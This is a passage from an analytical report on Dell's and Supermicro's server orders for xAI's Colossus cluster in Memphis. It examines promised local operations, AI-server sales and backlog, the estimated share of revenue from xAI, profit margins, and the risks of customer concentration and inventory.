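According to the same article, Dell can build, test and ship a single rack, test it again on site and hand it over within 24 hours. In its results for the quarter that ended in October 2026, Dell (2026) said that it tests the complete rack before shipping and has it running "within six hours of delivery". The six-hour figure covers less of the process than the 24-hour one because it counts only the time after the rack reaches the customer.

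Neither figure measures how quickly a cluster can start training. Colossus took 19 days from its first rack to its first training, 76 times as long as Dell's six hours. Most of that difference comes from connecting thousands of servers and making them work as one machine, so a customer could still wait weeks for a usable cluster even if every rack met the six-hour target. Dell published the six-hour figure in an earnings release to explain why customers turn orders into revenue sooner, and did not say how many racks it had measured or where.

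### The promise of operations in Memphis

The Greater Memphis Chamber announced the million-GPU expansion on 4 December 2024 and said that Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro "will be establishing operations in Memphis". In the announcement's subheading, the three firms are only "planning growth" in the region. The announcement gives no address, opening date, number of jobs or sum of money for any of them. It quotes Brent Mayo of xAI and the Chamber's president, Ted Townsend, but nobody from the suppliers.

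Local reporting suggests the plans were at an early stage. Two days before the announcement, Townsend and Mayo gave an interview to the Daily Memphian, a local news site. Drawing on that interview, Surrett (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI poised to invest billions of dollars in Memphis supercomputer*, reported that the suppliers "could soon invest" in manufacturing facilities and were exploring space in the city. The suppliers' executives had been visiting for months. The only detail about a location was that they would not build on the 552 acres xAI had recently leased near Colossus.

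On 5 December Liang posted that Supermicro would support the expansion by establishing "local operations/production, validation, service and support", according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro to help Musk scale xAI supercomputer to a million GPUs*. The article speculated about millions or even billions of dollars of investment and several thousand jobs, but Liang's post, as quoted there, included no such figures. "Production" would require a factory or at least an assembly site, while a few technicians and a store of spare parts could be enough for service and support.

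Michael Dell said that month that the company already had "a big team there" who were "resident in the facility" to make sure everything was working (Goldman, 2024, *Michael Dell says adoption of AI PCs is 'definitely delayed'*). He gave no headcount. "The facility" was evidently xAI's own building, so this is good evidence of Dell staff in Memphis but not of a Dell office or warehouse there. That team may even be most of what the Chamber meant by Dell's "operations".

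By the following March the promised sites were still in the future. Ritter and Kirk wrote that the three firms "will join" xAI in Memphis. Liang, who praised the Memphis project at the March conference, spoke of expanding from San Jose to the Midwest and the East Coast. Most Americans would place Memphis in neither region, though he may have been speaking loosely. *The dawn of the 'Digital Delta' dream* (Surrett, 2025), a June article on the city's technology ambitions, opened with examples from Chamber officials that included neither Dell nor Supermicro: xAI's expansion, a $50 million expansion by the manufacturer Hyosung HICO and Google's planned $10 billion data centre across the river.

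Web searches, including a news search for Supermicro, had found no Dell or Supermicro office, warehouse or lease in Memphis by early December 2026. The searches did not cover property, tax-incentive or job records, so they could have missed a small rented space or some local hiring. A factory would be much harder to miss. The Daily Memphian reported even on a 34,000-square-foot warehouse taken by Solaris Energy Infrastructure, another xAI vendor (Surrett, *XAI vendor secures facility in Memphis*).

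Dell and Supermicro probably built no factories in Memphis because they could serve the area without them. Both already shipped complete racks from factories elsewhere, and they could do the work that had to happen in Memphis inside xAI's own halls, as Dell's resident team did. Lack of demand is an unlikely reason, given how many GPUs xAI later ordered for Colossus 2.

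## What did the Colossus orders do for the two firms' AI-server businesses?

In spring 2024 Supermicro led the market for AI servers outside the largest cloud companies, and Dell was catching up. Supermicro's sales were $3.85 billion in the quarter that ended in March 2024, according to Supermicro (2025). Dell shipped $1.7 billion of AI servers in the quarter that ended in early May, according to Jeffrey Clarke's remarks in Invezz's *Elon Musk reveals Dell and SMCI as xAI suppliers* (2024). The comparison somewhat overstates Supermicro's lead because its figure includes ordinary servers. Dell was also taking orders faster than it could ship them. It booked $2.6 billion of AI-server orders that quarter, and its backlog (orders accepted but not yet delivered) rose by more than 30 percent to $3.8 billion.

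Dell had started from a weak position. Patel and colleagues put its share of publicly disclosed supercomputers at 7 percent, against 32.6 percent for Lenovo and 22.4 percent for HPE. They wrote that Dell's late start had made it Nvidia's lowest-priority partner, but by May 2024 they considered it arguably the highest-priority OEM.

Patel and colleagues did not think Nvidia's allocation of chips explained this rise, because buyers could get GPUs from either firm. That reasoning is convincing for an ordinary-sized order but less so for xAI, which wanted 100,000 GPUs in one summer and might still have cared which supplier Nvidia favoured. Two of the three big customers Dell had won, Tesla and xAI, were Musk's companies, so its progress depended partly on his preferences.

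### How investors reacted

Dell's shares rose as much as 8.3 percent on the morning of 20 June 2024, the day after Michael Dell and Musk posted about the servers. By 10:56 in New York they were up only about 1 percent at $150.63, Thomson reported. Supermicro was still up 8.2 percent at $995.45, a price from before its ten-for-one share split, and Nvidia was up 2.5 percent. Supermicro had announced plans for three new Silicon Valley facilities earlier that week, so its rise may not have been entirely due to xAI.

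News of the $5 billion GB200 deal in February 2025 also lifted Dell's shares, which rose as much as 6 percent to $116.88 before giving up some of the gain, according to Bloomberg. Even at that peak, they were 22 percent below their price on the morning of 20 June 2024, although Dell had delivered its part of the first phase in between. Other things evidently mattered more to investors than having xAI as a customer.

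### Dell's sales and backlog

Dell's AI-server business has since grown about thirteenfold by quarterly sales, and its backlog about thirty-five-fold:

| Quarter ended | AI-server sales | Backlog at the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $1.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| January 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $4 billion (calculated) |
| January 2026 | $9.0 billion | $43 billion |
| October 2026 | $22.0 billion | $132.3 billion |

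Dell (2026) reported AI-server revenue of $9.3 billion in FY25 and $24.7 billion in FY26, with fiscal years ending in January. Dell first forecast about $50 billion for FY27 and had raised that to about $60 billion by June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Its latest forecast is $78 billion.

The January 2025 backlog in the table is calculated from Dell's later orders, deliveries and backlog. Dell took $64.1 billion of AI orders in FY26, according to MarketBeat's *Dell Technologies Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. If it delivered about $25 billion and had $43 billion left, it must have started the year with roughly $4 billion, assuming no large cancellations. That is too little to include a $5 billion order from xAI, which fits the report that the two companies were still negotiating in mid-February.

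The quarterly figures also show roughly when xAI's racks appeared in Dell's accounts. Subtracting the first and last quarters of FY25 from the annual total leaves about $5.6 billion for the middle two, or an average of $2.8 billion each. Those two quarters ran from May to the start of November 2024 and covered the whole first phase of Colossus. Together they came to about $1.8 billion more than the first and last quarters combined. Dell's half of a $3 billion first phase would account for most of the difference.

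Dell's AI-server sales then fell to $2.0 billion in the quarter from November to January, while xAI was doubling the cluster. If Dell had supplied half of the second phase at the same price, xAI would have accounted for three quarters of those sales. Dell could have delivered some of the equipment earlier, but it may well have supplied less than half of the second phase.

Dell's AI-server sales made a much larger jump in mid-2025, from $1.9 billion in the quarter that ended in May to about $8.2 billion in the next, when xAI was preparing the first cluster at Colossus 2. A $5 billion order could explain most of the $6.3 billion increase, but so could deliveries to CoreWeave and other buyers of GB200s. Dell doesn't break the figure down by customer.

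### Supermicro's sales and margins

Supermicro's fiscal year ends in June, so the September quarter is its first. The quarter in 2024 covered the summer in which it delivered its part of Colossus's first phase:

| Quarter ended | Sales | Gross margin | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $5.9 billion | 13.1% | $424 million |
| September 2025 | $5.0 billion | 9.3% | $168 million |
| September 2026 | $19.9 billion | 12.7% | $1,594 million |

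Gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct cost of the products. The 2024 and 2025 figures are from Supermicro (2025). The 2026 figures are from *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (secwatch.observer, 2026), which summarizes the company's filing. Supermicro expects sales of $72 billion to $82 billion for all of FY27.

By autumn 2025 Dell had overtaken Supermicro. Dell's AI servers alone brought in about $5.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October, more than all of Supermicro's products did in the September quarter. Supermicro has grown very quickly since then but is still behind. AI systems made up about 71 percent of its sales in the September 2026 quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings*. That is some $14 billion, compared with Dell's $22 billion.

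Colossus probably mattered a lot to Supermicro's American business in FY25. The company's total sales rose by $7.0 billion that year, to $22.0 billion, but Supermicro's *Form 10-K* (2025) shows only $2.9 billion of the increase came from shipments within the United States. If xAI bought $1.5 billion of servers for the first phase, it accounted for about half of the American increase. If Supermicro also supplied half of the second phase, its American sales to everyone else may not have grown.

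### How much of the business was xAI?

Neither firm publishes its sales to xAI, so any estimate depends on reported order values. The estimate below assumes that analyst Woo Jin Ho's figure of $3 billion for the first phase was right, that Dell and Supermicro split the money equally, and that the second phase cost the same as the first. It also assumes that Dell completed the GB200 order at $5 billion and delivered all of it in FY26.

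| Order | Value | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell's half of the first phase | $1.5 billion | Dell's FY25 AI-server revenue | 16% |
| Dell's GB200 order | $5 billion | Dell's FY26 AI-server revenue | 20% |
| Another order of $5 billion | $5 billion | Dell's FY27 AI-server forecast | 6% |
| Supermicro's half of the first phase | $1.5 billion | Supermicro's total FY25 sales | 7% |
| Supermicro's half of both phases | $3 billion | Supermicro's total FY25 sales | 14% |

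The first row is the least certain of the Dell estimates. If Dell's racks held half as many GPUs as Supermicro's, its part of the first phase would have been worth about $1 billion, or 11 percent of its AI-server revenue. If Dell had supplied half of both phases, its share would have been worth 32 percent of that revenue. The two firms' percentages aren't directly comparable, because Supermicro's total includes products other than AI servers. The first-phase order was less than 2 percent of Dell's total revenue, and the GB200 order was about 4 percent.

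Dell booked $60.2 billion of AI orders in the quarter of FY27 that ended in October 2026, twelve times the value of the GB200 deal. The market has far outgrown the early orders, but this comparison doesn't show what xAI is buying now.

American companies have to disclose when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of their revenue. Dell reported no such customer for FY25. This is almost no evidence of how much xAI spent, because 10 percent of Dell's revenue that year was $9.6 billion, more than its revenue from all AI servers.

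In FY26 one customer did pass the threshold, accounting for 12 percent of Dell's revenue, or about $13.6 billion, nearly all of it from the infrastructure division. That is more than two and a half times the reported $5 billion GB200 order. If the customer was xAI, Dell probably supplied both of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 within the fiscal year. Together they have 220,000 GPUs, so the average price would be about $62,000 per GPU, compared with the $45,000 that the GB200 order implies for the first cluster. This is possible because the second cluster uses a newer chip, but CoreWeave is at least as good a candidate.

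Supermicro disclosed one customer above 10 percent of revenue in FY24, which ended on 30 June 2024. The first rack seems to have reached Memphis a few days later, so Colossus is very unlikely to account for that customer. In FY25 Supermicro had four customers above the 10 percent threshold, which was $2.2 billion. At Ho's implied price of $30,000 per GPU, xAI would have reached that by buying about 73,000 of its 200,000 GPUs from Supermicro. xAI was probably one of the four if Supermicro kept close to half of the second phase, and probably not if Dell took most of it.

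### What was Colossus worth as a reference?

A very large installation can help a supplier win other customers by showing that its racks work and that it can deliver them in quantity. Supermicro has used Colossus heavily in its marketing. Management said on an earnings call, transcribed by AlphaStreet, that the number of customers placing large orders for complete racks rose from two in FY24 to four in FY25. Supermicro was aiming for six to eight in FY26.

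Supermicro may have gained more from the experience with liquid cooling than from the publicity. During FY25 it introduced a new generation of its cooling system and a package that combines servers, cooling and other data-centre equipment with installation services. Both followed its deliveries to Memphis, although its engineers would have learned from other customers too. The company says it is on track to produce more than 4,000 liquid-cooled racks a month by December 2026. At that rate it could build about 780 racks, half of Colossus's first phase, in six days.

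For Dell the effect is even harder to isolate. It had already won business at CoreWeave and Tesla before Michael Dell announced the xAI order, and spending on AI servers grew so fast afterwards that almost any competent supplier would have grown. In February 2025 analysts expected Dell to ship $14 billion of AI servers in FY26, Bloomberg reported. Dell shipped over $10 billion more than that. Even if the analysts had left out the GB200 order entirely, that order would explain less than half of the difference.

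### Did the orders make money?

Ho wrote in February 2025 that the GB200 deal would establish Dell as a leading supplier but that its effect on profit was "less clear". Dell's later results largely support this. A year later, the company said its AI servers were heading for a mid-single-digit operating margin, the share of revenue left after both product costs and running costs. At 5 percent, a $5 billion order would earn $250 million, only about 3 percent of Dell's operating income in FY26.

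AI servers provided 41 percent of the revenue of Dell's infrastructure division in FY26 but, at a 5 percent margin, only about 17 percent of its operating income. Ordinary servers, networking and storage earned the rest. Dell's overall gross margin fell from 22.2 percent to 20.0 percent that year, and to 17.8 percent in the quarter that ended in May 2026, as AI servers made up more of its sales.

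Dell's operating income rose 31 percent in FY26 despite the lower margins, partly because it sold far more equipment while its operating expenses fell slightly. By the quarter that ended in October 2026, the infrastructure division was earning $7.1 billion, a margin of about 17 percent, according to Dell. If AI servers still made 5 percent, they contributed only about $1.1 billion of that. So the xAI order very likely added to Dell's profit, but modestly. The terms of that order could have been worse for Dell than average, since a buyer of xAI's size with another supplier available can bargain hard.

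Supermicro had less ordinary business than Dell to offset the effect of the orders. In FY25, the year it delivered most of its Colossus equipment, its gross margin fell from 13.8 to 11.1 percent. TradingView's *Super Micro Computer Inc SEC 10-K Report* attributes the drop to competitive pricing and a different mix of products and customers. Sales rose by $7.0 billion, but gross profit rose by only about $0.4 billion, or 5 cents for each extra dollar of sales, and net income fell slightly.

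Some later AI-server sales were probably less profitable than those for the first phase of Colossus. Supermicro's margin was higher in the September 2024 quarter than in any of the next six quarters. It was lowest in the quarter that ended in December 2025, when Supermicro (2026) reported a gross margin of 6.3 percent on record sales of $12.7 billion.

Supermicro's gross margin then recovered sharply when its sales mix changed. Supermicro (2026) reported a margin of 17.5 percent for the June 2026 quarter, after forecasting 8.2 to 8.4 percent, though the reported figures were preliminary and its board was reviewing some transactions over export controls. AI systems made up 59 percent of sales that quarter. When their share rose to 71 percent the next quarter, the margin fell to 12.7 percent, and management cited the higher share of AI as a main reason. Management expects a margin of about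 12 percent for FY27 as a whole because large AI systems earn lower margins than sales to ordinary businesses. The doubt Ho raised about Dell therefore applies better to Supermicro.

### Few buyers and a lot of parts

One customer provided 63 percent of Supermicro's sales in the December 2025 quarter, according to Hsiao in *Supermicro’s AI boom comes with a risk*. That is about $8 billion in three months. The figures don't identify the customer as xAI, but any supplier with a customer of that size faces the same risk. The buyer can press for a lower price, and if it delays or changes an order, the supplier's results change too.

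Delays have affected Supermicro's sales. In August 2025 its management blamed a sales shortfall partly on a major new customer that had changed its specifications. In the September 2026 quarter, about $2.3 billion of sales came from installations that should have happened earlier. Management now says that the readiness of customers' buildings and the supply of components limit its sales more than demand does.

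In the meantime the supplier has to pay for the parts. Supermicro normally gives customers 30 to 60 days to pay, though some pay in advance. On 30 June 2024, just before xAI's first rack arrived, it held $4.3 billion of inventory, including $3.3 billion of finished goods, some of which were presumably waiting to go to Memphis. Two years later it held $12.9 billion of inventory, according to Supermicro (2026). Unsold parts also lose value when Nvidia brings out a new generation, and Supermicro wrote down its inventory by $232 million in FY25, up from $83 million the year before.

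As a result, Supermicro's operations used $6.8 billion of cash in FY26, even though it reported a net profit of $2.2 billion. Almost all of the outflow came in the March 2026 quarter, when Supermicro reported using $6.6 billion. It borrowed more and raised about $5.6 billion by selling shares in June 2026. Most of those were preferred shares, which cost it about $75 million a quarter in dividends.

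Dell grew without this strain. In FY26, its inventories and the money customers owed it rose by about $11 billion, but the amount it owed suppliers rose by almost $13 billion. The suppliers in effect financed the growth, and Dell's operations produced $11.2 billion of cash. Dell still carries some of the risk, having committed to $16.8 billion of purchases for FY27.

This difference may have helped Dell at xAI. Supermicro's management said a shortage of capital had limited its production until it filed its overdue annual report. By then, Dell was reportedly close to winning the GB200 order.
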